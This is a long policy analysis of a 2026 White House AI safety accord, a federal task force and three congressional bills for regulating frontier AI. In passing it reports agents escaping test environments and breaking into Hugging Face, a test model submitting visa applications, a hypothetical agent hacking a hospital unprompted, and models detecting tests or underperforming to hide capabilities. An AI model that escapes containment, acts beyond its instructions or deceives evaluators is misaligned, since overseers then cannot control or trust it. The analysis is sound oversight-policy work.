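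He gave his reasons to reporters after a White House lunch with technology executives. He said that outsiders would find it very hard to examine the models because "they're very complex", and that he had seen "tremendous self-policing" in the industry. He also said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch anyone who misused a model. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the accord as a stopgap while Congress is at an impasse and Trump opposes legislation.

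The accord probably appealed to Trump because it let him respond to public alarm five weeks before the midterms without supporting a law. The companies got his endorsement and took on no legal duties. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both called it "a start", but Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as mission accomplished, as Basu (2026) put it in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

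### What the companies promised

Trump published the document as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that the name is misleading because "super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI. On the same day, he ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with the new term. The commitments therefore apply to the frontier models that companies already train and sell.

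Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promises four layers of controls and audits:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats. It also makes sure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
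2. **An internal team.** Staff check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent organisation assesses whether the controls work.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but promised to carry them out either way.

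Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI (part of SpaceX), Amodei for Anthropic and Zuckerberg for Meta. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Their refusal matters because Microsoft develops its own frontier models and both companies run other developers' models in their data centres.

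The accord addresses the summer's incidents better than the kill switch bills do. OpenAI could already stop its agents in July. Its main failure was that people who saw warning signs in May did not get the company to act on them. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacks. A team assigned to follow up such warnings and report to a board committee might have made them harder to ignore.

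None of the four layers limits how capable a model may become or how fast a company may build the next one. The text that Webindia123 quotes does not mention automated research or say when a company must stop. A developer could satisfy all four layers while racing towards recursive self-improvement, as long as its controls appeared to work.

### Who runs the SI Force

The Super Intelligence Force (SI Force) is a committee of officials who already have other jobs. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and Sacks are also members. The group answers to Trump and his chief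 of staff, Susie Wiles, and has no budget or statutory authority.

Two of the vice chairs are in an awkward position. Ferguson's FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the non-profit METR over agents that escaped their test environments. METR is one of the few organisations experienced in independently evaluating frontier models, so investigating it could discourage others from doing work that the accord requires. Michael's department is fighting Anthropic in court over the company's designation as a supply-chain risk, and he is in charge of the system through which Anthropic is supposed to report its mistakes.

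### The charter and the 120 days

Ruberry reported on October 4 that the SI Force would complete a report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's responsibility. The group held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted its charter. Adopting the charter started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The period ends on February 12, 2027.

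At the October meeting, the group also agreed to commission the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to produce a separate study of AI risk. The study will cover threats to computer systems and critical infrastructure, biological risks, risks from technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The last topic is closest to the researchers' fears, since it could include models that evade their developers' control. The group did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

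Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. Michael is responsible for the reporting protocol, which should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, in which users get a model to ignore its safeguards. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the group's first case, which involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The leaders warned the companies that they would not tolerate late reports, inadequate fixes or "a failure to take responsibility".

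The group itself cannot punish anyone, so the force of that warning comes from its leaders' other jobs. The FTC can investigate a company, and the Pentagon can stop buying from it. These are serious threats, but a company cannot know in advance which failures would trigger them. California's law is clearer because it sets a deadline for reports and a maximum fine.

### The deadlines of December 3

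The accord had no dates until the SI Force met the six companies on December 3. The White House published the resulting schedule, which Stan (2026) reproduces in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
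| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have its committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping its promises |

The accord sets no deadline for auditors to finish, so a company could hire one in December and still have no completed audit a year later. The board meeting is only an aim under the accord. Faisal (2026) noted in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the accord has no penalty for companies that miss a deadline.

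Another weakness is that the deadlines require companies to hire their auditors a month before they have standards for the auditors to check. Each company then writes its own minimum standards, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company meets very low standards. The companies' joint meetings might produce a common standard, but the schedule does not require one. The auditors report to the board, and nothing in the four layers requires anyone to publish their findings.

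Some of the promises may also change little. OpenAI set up a board committee on safety in 2024, but the break-in at Hugging Face still happened. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who displease him. The external audits may be the most valuable part, because outsiders with proper access could check claims the public now has to take on trust.

### Does Washington now approve models before release?

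No law requires a company to get the administration's permission to release a frontier model, although several reports in 2026 gave that impression. The review in Trump's June order is voluntary. The order allows the government up to 30 days of early access, while the draft he rejected in May allowed up to 90 and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

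In practice, companies have had reason to wait for permission since the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a preview later that month, it said this kind of government process should not become "the long-term default". The administration cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly on July 8, twelve days after the preview, according to an Axios report cited by the Center for American Progress.

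The administration also began to influence who could use new models early. Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen the partners for their most powerful hacking models themselves. In July, two people told CNBC that officials were now dictating which companies and organisations got access. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which reprinted the story.

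Officials then finalised the review framework in August but shared it only with companies that might take part. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) confirmed that participation was voluntary. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump on September 9 to publish it. The framework was still secret in mid-October, and Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether companies could still share models with foreign governments.

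The legal basis for requiring approval is weak. Just Security, a law and policy website, points out that the June order invokes no statute that would allow mandatory licensing, and predicts that courts would stop any attempt to impose it. But a company has little to sue over if the government only makes a request. Export controls, by contrast, rest on a statute, and Congress exempted most decisions under it from the usual court review of agency actions.

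The report is wrong about the law but partly right about what happens in practice. A company may legally release a model without asking permission, but it knows what happened to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress calls this de facto licensing. Conner is the center's vice president for technology policy, so his article is not independent support. But the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reached the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

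The clearest examples are still Anthropic's two models and GPT-5.6, too few to establish that every frontier model now needs approval. The more certain problem is that outsiders cannot tell whether they all do. The Center for American Progress describes hypothetical cases in which the administration gives one political party early access to a new model, or holds back a company's model while a rival in which the president's family has invested releases its own. It offers no evidence that either has happened. Published criteria would make such favouritism easier to detect. A bill in Congress would make approval a legal requirement.

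The review is also a poor safeguard against extinction. The June order selects models by their hacking ability, so officials could clear one that is bad at hacking but very good at automating AI research.

### Whether self-regulation works

Self-regulation has two advantages here. Companies know their own models better than any agency does, and they can act quickly. Within three weeks of the September warnings, the six companies had promised external audits, whereas Illinois's audit requirement does not start until January 2028.

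Five of the six signatories of the 2026 accord had already made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic were among seven companies that did so in July 2023, and Nvidia joined that September. The commitments covered matters such as cybersecurity, research on discrimination and watermarks for AI-generated content. The Verge Today noted that there were no consequences for breaking them.

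In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that had eventually signed the 2023 commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero. The researchers used only public information, so a company with good security that it never described would also have scored zero. Their results still suggest that voluntary commitments change some companies' behaviour much more than others', and that outsiders often can't tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

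xAI did not sign in 2023, but it has a record on deadlines. It promised at an international summit in 2024 to publish a safety framework. In February 2025 it released a draft and said a revised version would follow within three months, but the revision took about six.

Other industries have tried self-regulation for much longer. The chemical industry started a programme called Responsible Care after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. In a study published in 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members were reducing their toxic emissions more slowly than other chemical companies. At the time, the programme had no outside inspections and no real penalties, so a company could benefit from the reputation of membership without doing what it required.

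Nuclear power is the best example of success. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects every plant and compares the results in front of the companies' chief executives. A poor rating can raise a plant's insurance costs. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the end of the 1990s, though stricter federal regulation also contributed.

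Even there, peer pressure sometimes needed government backing. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the federal regulator closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The following year, a harsh letter from the institute to the owner's board helped force out top executives.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) supervises American brokerages. It is a private body, but the law requires almost every firm that trades with the public to join. FINRA can fine or expel members, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its rules. FINRA still missed Bernard Madoff's huge fraud, and said afterwards that his investment advisory business was outside its jurisdiction. An AI body that checked only released models would have a similar gap in its oversight, because the worst risks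 may come from models a company uses internally.

| | Who belongs | Who checks | What a company risks by failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies that chose to sign | An auditor the company hires | Nothing under the accord |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Members of a trade association | Mainly the companies themselves | Very little |
| Nuclear operators' institute | Every US operator | The institute's inspectors | Higher insurance costs and peer pressure; the federal regulator can close the plant |
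| FINRA | Almost all brokerages, by law | FINRA's examiners | Fines or expulsion |

The accord is much closer to Responsible Care than to the other two, although its external auditors are an improvement. AI companies also have weaker reasons to police one another than nuclear operators did. A disaster at one AI company would probably bring strict rules for all of them, just as another reactor accident would have hurt every operator. But most American utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers, whereas an AI company that takes extra care may lose customers to a less careful rival.

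### The Council on Foreign Relations' advice

In the Council's article, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, expects Clayton to let the six companies set up a self-regulatory organisation. Clayton knows this kind of organisation well because he oversaw one, FINRA, when he chaired the SEC. Nguyen thinks the approach could work, but he names five areas where it could go wrong: who sets the standards, whether the public and allies accept them, how to respond to incidents, how to make open-weight models safe, and competition with China.

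He argues that nobody will trust six companies that define safety for themselves. He wants a national laboratory such as Sandia, or a similar research centre, to help decide what to measure. He would also admit banks, health companies, government laboratories and public-interest groups as members. If the companies rejected these members' advice, the members could say so publicly or appeal to a government overseer. The SI Force and the new organisation would jointly write procedures for reporting major incidents.

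Admitting outsiders is the best of these ideas, because it would give people who don't profit from AI a formal way to object. Nguyen is less convincing when he complains that the companies would use three "narrow" safety measures: whether AI can develop itself, how dangerous its hacking, biological and chemical abilities are, and how well people can control it. These measures matter most for extinction risk, and adding others, such as whether models leak personal data, could leave less time for them.

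His proposal also lacks the feature that makes FINRA effective, which is that firms cannot simply leave. He sensibly wants the SI Force to assess whether the government needs new enforcement powers, but the organisation would be weak until it had them, and Microsoft and Amazon could stay outside.

### The critics' case

Supporters of light regulation mostly welcomed the accord. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called it a positive step in many ways but thought it left questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

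Critics objected to relying on the companies' goodwill. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change to the "race dynamics" behind unsafe decisions could reduce the harm. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, considers companies' voluntary reports insufficient. He wants mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate and more visibility into how companies use models internally.

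Arnold's demands would fill the accord's clearest gap. Only OpenAI could have warned the government in May about what its agents were doing, and the accord would still let it decide that such a warning was unnecessary. OpenAI also fired three safety researchers ten days after signing, in a dispute that involved contact with METR, so staff may hesitate to be frank with the auditor it hires.

A class-action lawsuit may soon test Pascal's point about liability. Duball reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer fraud law in the Hugging Face incident, and that the plaintiffs argue the agents' autonomy is no excuse. A ruling against OpenAI would give developers a financial reason to take the four layers seriously.

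The accord could also have some legal force. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might bring a case against one that advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned. It would be much harder for the FTC to act against a company that openly abandoned its promises. Holding such a company to them would take a law, which the SI Force could recommend in its February report.

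## Three bills for a federal regulator of frontier AI

Three bills in Congress would give the federal government the legal powers over frontier AI that the White House accord lacks. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act dates from July 2026, and she revised it in November. On December 2, Representatives Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the next day.

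All three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee the testing of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an overview in the newsletter Transformer. They consider SAFE the strongest bill.

### How the bills differ

SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies. FRONTIER and MONITOR would instead leave testing to independent verification organisations, private bodies that examine AI developers much as accounting firms audit a company's books.

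In the table, an asterisk marks details from FRONTIER's July version, and a dash means that Hashim and colleagues mention no such provision.

| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Models | Trained with more than 10^26 operations; about five companies face the strictest duties* | Advanced models | Frontier models |
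| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government staff |
| Approval before release | Not needed | Needed | Model must meet federal standards |
| Binding safety standards | No | Set through approval | Yes |
| Power to block a model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New liability rules | – | – | Developers answer for unintended actions their models take against third parties |
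| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
| Start | Main rules due within 180 days* | – | Emergency orders almost immediately; most duties after 18 months |

FRONTIER began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Trahan and Jay Obernolte published in June. They turned its core into a bill in only seven weeks, as *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out. The haste showed in the July text, which, according to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, created the regulator in one line of its definitions. Yet this official would have to license the verifiers, police their conflicts of interest and write the rules for their assessments. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the official, and a Secretary who disliked the law could easily leave such a thinly defined office short of staff.

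MONITOR would in effect turn the administration's informal approval of new models into law. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and wanted a law requiring every company to accept them.

An overworked regulator would let dangerous models through under FRONTIER, because a company can release its model unless somebody intervenes, but would hold up safe ones under MONITOR, which requires approval. American drug companies faced similar delays around 1990, when the Food and Drug Administration often took two years or more to review a new medicine. In 1992, Congress let the agency charge companies fees, and the waits fell sharply.

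### One model under the three bills

Suppose a company starts training a model in January. In June its researchers begin using the model to design and run experiments for the next one. In September the company wants to sell the first model. In November an agent running on it breaks into a hospital's network without being told to.

In January, only SAFE would give the regulator a routine way to intervene, because under that bill CAISI could already have limited the computing power the company could use. According to BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, FRONTIER's July version would let the Commerce Secretary suspend development only if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That would be hard to establish for a half-trained model. MONITOR's approval rule would not apply yet.

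In June, SAFE's evaluators would have to test the model before the researchers could use it. MONITOR requires approval only for release, so the company could use the model internally without it. Under FRONTIER, the outcome would depend on how closely the verifiers were watching. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece on the original Obernolte-Trahan proposal, describes verifiers who monitor risks continuously but need to report only twice a year. A problem they noticed in June might not reach the government until December unless they raised it early.

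In September, MONITOR would make the company wait for the regulator's approval. Under SAFE, government staff would test the model again, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release. Under FRONTIER, the company could release the model unless the Secretary stopped it. The same opinion piece describes another approach, in which a verifier finds a model too dangerous and a state or federal attorney general goes to court.

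By November, all three regulators would be reacting to harm. FRONTIER's July version gave companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says these incidents include loss of control, stolen model weights, and a model deceiving its developer outside a planned test in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. If an agent broke in without being told to, that would probably qualify as loss of control. Under SAFE, the hospital could also sue the developer.

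The bills therefore differ most in June. Under MONITOR, a company could automate its research without asking for approval, as long as it kept the model to itself.

### SAFE's limits on the pace of development

SAFE is the first bill to directly address pacing and recursive self-improvement, according to Hashim and colleagues. Under the bill, CAISI could require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or to limit the inputs used to develop frontier models. It could also require a set level of "meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

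This comes closer than any other bill to providing the tools that signatories of the July letter wanted, though it could bind only companies subject to American law. It is also more flexible than Sanders and Casar's ban because CAISI could tighten or loosen the limits as evidence came in. But the power is optional, so a government that wanted to race could set very loose limits or none.

Growth in capabilities is the most natural thing to limit but the hardest to measure. One possible measure is METR's test of how long a task models can handle. If the best model can do 12-hour tasks and CAISI allows this length to double every eight months, the limit after a year would be about 34 hours. At the recent pace of one doubling every four months, models would reach 96 hours in that time.

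To enforce the 34-hour limit, CAISI would need many tasks that take a skilled person most of a working week, and would have to pay people to do them so it could time them. The results would still depend on which tasks it chose. A model might manage programming tasks that take a person 60 hours but only laboratory planning tasks that take 10, and CAISI would have to decide which number counted. A company could also raise an existing model's score without further training by giving it better software tools.

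A company might also find out only after training a model that it had broken the limit. CAISI would then have to decide whether the company must delete the model, lock it away or wait before using it. A severe penalty would give the company a reason to make the model look less capable in tests. Evaluators could check for deliberate underperformance, but the company would want to hide it, and the model might also behave in ways that conceal it.

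Limits on inputs such as computing power would be easier to check, but they control progress only indirectly. If better algorithms tripled what each chip could do in a year, a company that also doubled its computing power would have six times as much effective computing. To limit that increase to a doubling, CAISI would have to make the company cut its computing power by a third every year, and companies would object. The limit would also have to cover all of a company's models, or researchers could get around it as they did when OpenAI restricted Astra.

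Human oversight is probably the most promising of the three, but it depends on what counts as "meaningful." If agents propose 10,000 experiments a day and 50 people review them, each person has to judge 200. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than two and a half minutes for each experiment, so most approvals would be a formality. CAISI could instead require people to approve a few larger decisions, such as starting a big training run or letting a new model help build its successor. Reviewers would have time to think about those, and evaluators working inside the company could ask the reviewers to explain their decisions.

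An initial rule could combine a rough cap on computing power with human approval of each new generation of AI. The rule would be crude, but CAISI could check compliance without first working out how to measure intelligence.

### The 18-month delay

Most of SAFE's duties would not begin until 18 months after it became law. If the president signed it in June 2027, they would start in December 2028. At the recent pace, METR's task length would double four or five times in those 18 months, reaching roughly 23 times its starting value. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028, nine months before the limits on automated research could apply.

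A delay would give the regulator time to write rules and hire staff. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments, answer the important ones and issue a final version, and courts can strike down rules that skip these steps. CAISI would also have to hire evaluators and agree with each company on how they would work. The July version of FRONTIER gave its regulator only 180 days to write rules on three subjects: what companies' safety frameworks must contain, how to license verifiers, and when a modified model counts as substantially changed. Agencies often miss such deadlines, so the shorter timetable might not have saved much time.

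The Commerce Secretary would get the power to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. This is the most important power to have early, and it would give orders like the one against Anthropic in June a clearer legal basis. But for the first 18 months the Secretary would have no evaluators inside the companies and would depend on voluntary testing, whistleblowers or the companies' own reports. OpenAI took weeks to understand what its agents were doing, so an official in Washington would have had little chance of ordering a halt in time.

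Congress could make the simpler duties take effect sooner. State laws already require companies to write safety frameworks and incident reports, so a federal reporting duty could start within weeks. CAISI could also place evaluators in the companies before it finished the standards, and use what they learned to improve them.

### CAISI's money and staff

The most practical objection to SAFE is that CAISI is too small. *Check Before Launch*, a paper from the centrist think tank Third Way, calls for mandatory testing but warns that CAISI's $15 million budget can't pay for systematic assessments. If an evaluator costs $300,000 a year including overheads, the whole budget would pay for 50 people, with nothing left for computing power. Split among five companies, there would be ten evaluators at each, and some would have to watch thousands of staff and many more agents.

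More money could solve much of this. The Great American AI Act would have authorised licence fees and $100 million a year for CAISI, ArcaMax reported. On the same assumption, $100 million would pay for more than 300 evaluators. But an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money in a separate law each year. Fees are more dependable. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant, recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. Five AI companies could cover the $100 million with $20 million each, about 0.1% of what OpenAI or Anthropic was earning a year in early 2026.

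Hiring would be harder than paying for computers, because the companies offer researchers far more than the government can. CAISI also exists in its current form only because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it, and a later Secretary could close it unless it has a basis in law. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* noted that the June draft would have provided one.

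The alternative is to rely on private verifiers instead of a federal agency. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the idea, argued in a statement collected by Capitol Releases that detailed rules would soon be out of date. He wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" that are accountable for results. Private firms can pay more than an agency and change their methods faster.

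Competition could also make verifiers lenient, because a company that chooses and pays its own examiner will prefer an easy one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many of the top ratings turned out to be worthless. To prevent such leniency, FRONTIER's July version required rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest and funding.

Letting the regulator assign the verifiers would work better. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. AI is much harder to measure than factory pollution, but the verifiers' incentives would be similar.

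The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis of OpenAI's federal blueprint, makes a good case for government testing. It argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a private industry that would first have to be built. SAFE fits this advice better than the other two bills, provided Congress funds it.

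### Dangers that tests would miss

A model that passes a test may still be dangerous. Current models can often detect when they are being tested, and evaluators can't look for a danger that nobody has thought of. If one team has a 60% chance of finding a hidden problem, a second team with the same chance, working independently, raises the chance that at least one of them finds it to 84%. But the second team adds almost nothing if the model hides the problem from both teams in the same way.

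Approval could then make things worse by giving customers false confidence. It might even help the company in court, where the company could argue that the government had checked its product. Congress should therefore specify that passing a test does not protect a developer from lawsuits.

Tests will miss some dangers under any of the three bills, but evaluators can do more than run tests. Government staff inside a company could read the model's reasoning, examine its behaviour in ordinary use and talk to the people who trained it. An outside evaluator at OpenAI who heard about the warning signs in May could have pressed the company to investigate. The limits of testing are a reason to watch models continuously, which SAFE would make easier.

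### Models that companies keep to themselves

SAFE covers models before both internal and external deployment, which closes the largest gap in MONITOR. But a company also runs a model during training and testing, before deploying it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. If SAFE's checks began only when the company was ready to deploy the model, they could have come too late.

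A rule on containment would help, because it would apply from the start of testing. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's original sponsors, was pushing for such a rule after the break-in (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The law could, for example, require developers to keep models off the open internet during tests, and to have outsiders try to get through the barriers before testing begins. Companies would complain about the inconvenience, but stricter isolation is feasible, since OpenAI adopted it voluntarily in August.

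### Liability for what models do

SAFE would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. At present, a company hacked by rogue agents usually has to show that the developer was careless. If courts read SAFE's rule as strict liability, the victim would have to prove only that the model carried out the hack and that the hack caused damage. This would be fair in a case like Hugging Face's, since the developer could have prevented the break-in much more easily than the victim could.

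The word "unintended" will cause arguments. A developer can plausibly say that it didn't intend a customer's agent to hack a hospital, but the customer may have told the agent to get the hospital's data by any means necessary. A court would have to divide the blame between them. If developers always paid, customers would have less reason to be careful.

The rule would also do little about a disaster whose damage exceeded the developer's assets. Congress could require insurance, as it does for nuclear power. American reactor operators must carry private cover and jointly pay for accidents up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Insurers would then have a financial reason to inspect AI companies, and would charge developers with poor controls more. But insurers would struggle to set a price for accidents that have never happened.

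The Institute for Security and Technology thought that OpenAI's blueprint covered liability with only a single principle, and that the force of the other duties would depend on turning that principle into a workable standard. SAFE goes further by specifying who is liable and for what. It is the only one of the three bills for which Hashim and colleagues describe new liability rules. The sponsors of the other two could add similar rules without changing how their bills handle testing.

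### The cost to small developers

Rules with fixed costs hurt small companies most. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion and 20% for one that brings in $50 million. The small company may give up or sell itself to a big one.

FRONTIER's sponsors tried to avoid this by basing the duties on a company's size. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the July version, said it focused on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Only the top tier, perhaps five developers, would have needed continuing assessments by verifiers. The June draft had fully exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

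These thresholds almost completely resolve the objection, but a rule based on revenue could miss a start-up, which can spend billions of dollars on a frontier model before it sells anything. Training spending is a better guide to the danger, and any company that can afford to build a frontier model can also pay someone to examine it.

### The wish for one national rule

Obernolte and Franklin presented the July bill as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, defended the bill's limited preemption. The bill would override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models but generally leave states free to regulate how people use AI.

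Many people who liked the rest of the proposal opposed preemption, which lost it votes on both sides. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework yet for frontier AI but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter".

None of the three bills now overrides stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Jacobs describes SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). If a federal floor required companies to report incidents within 72 hours, for instance, California's 15-day deadline would no longer matter, and New York's 72-hour deadline would add no burden. A state could still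 require reports within 24 hours.

Companies would mostly have to follow the strictest rule in each area, which is inconvenient but manageable for the few very rich companies involved. The complaint would be more serious if states began setting different technical standards and a model had to pass fifty tests. Congress could then require states to accept the federal test results but leave them free to set other duties.

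### What the companies want

In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. A spokesperson told AFP that the bill would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security (New Vision, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, 2026). It would also preempt some state laws.

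The government could block a model under Anthropic's draft bill only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found such an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

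In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) considered the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now. The main problem is the word "imminent". A model that is very good at automating AI research might pose no imminent threat but still help build a model that does. Anthropic has warned about that danger since June, but its draft would give the government little power to act on it. Under the payment rule, evaluators would also want to be hired again. Still, the draft would make testing compulsory, which no federal law does.

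OpenAI's blueprint includes testing through CAISI, private assessors and liability for severe harms, so as written it is fairly close to these bills. Neither company's proposal contains anything like SAFE's limits on growth. Both companies endorsed the July letter's call for the option of pacing AI, and their response to SAFE will be a good test of whether they would accept the government having that option.

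### Republicans and safety groups

Maloy said she supported SAFE because companies should "show they've done their homework" before people widely use their systems. She also liked that it left room for Utah's own safeguards. With her support, SAFE is the only one of the three bills with Republican backing. FRONTIER had three Republican sponsors in July, but Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version. Trahan says they are still talking.

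Other Republicans have supported parts of the idea. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, wants a kill switch for models that "go rogue", according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). But their draft would also have overridden state laws. Most Republicans who accept a power to block models still want something in return, and overriding state laws is the obvious thing to ask for.

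Safety groups have long wanted most of what the new bills contain. Americans for Responsible Innovation called the July version of FRONTIER an improvement on the June draft, but objected to its preemption and its lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. The revision deals with the objection to preemption. A whistleblower channel would matter even more under SAFE, because staff are most likely to know whether a company is keeping to its limits on research.

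### Prospects in 2027

None of the bills will become law in the current Congress. SAFE's sponsors are still asking for comments on their draft, and the other two bills have almost no time left before they lapse on January 3. In October, some Democrats feared that Republicans would use the lame-duck session to push through a weaker bill, but no such bill had passed by early December. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer (Saxena, 2026), but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

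After the Democratic victory in November, a bill will be easier to pass in the House than in the Senate, where supporters would still need Republican votes to end debate. Trump could also veto a bill that passed both chambers. Supporters agree on almost everything else but are divided over whether to use government evaluators or private verifiers, and they will have to choose.

A combined bill is the most likely way forward. It could include FRONTIER's size thresholds, a power to block dangerous models, and SAFE's evaluators for the few biggest companies. Trump might find MONITOR's approval rule easier to accept than its critics expect, because his officials already review new models. He would find limits on growth much harder to accept, having told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Negotiators are therefore most likely to drop SAFE's pacing provisions, although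 these address the researchers' warnings most directly.
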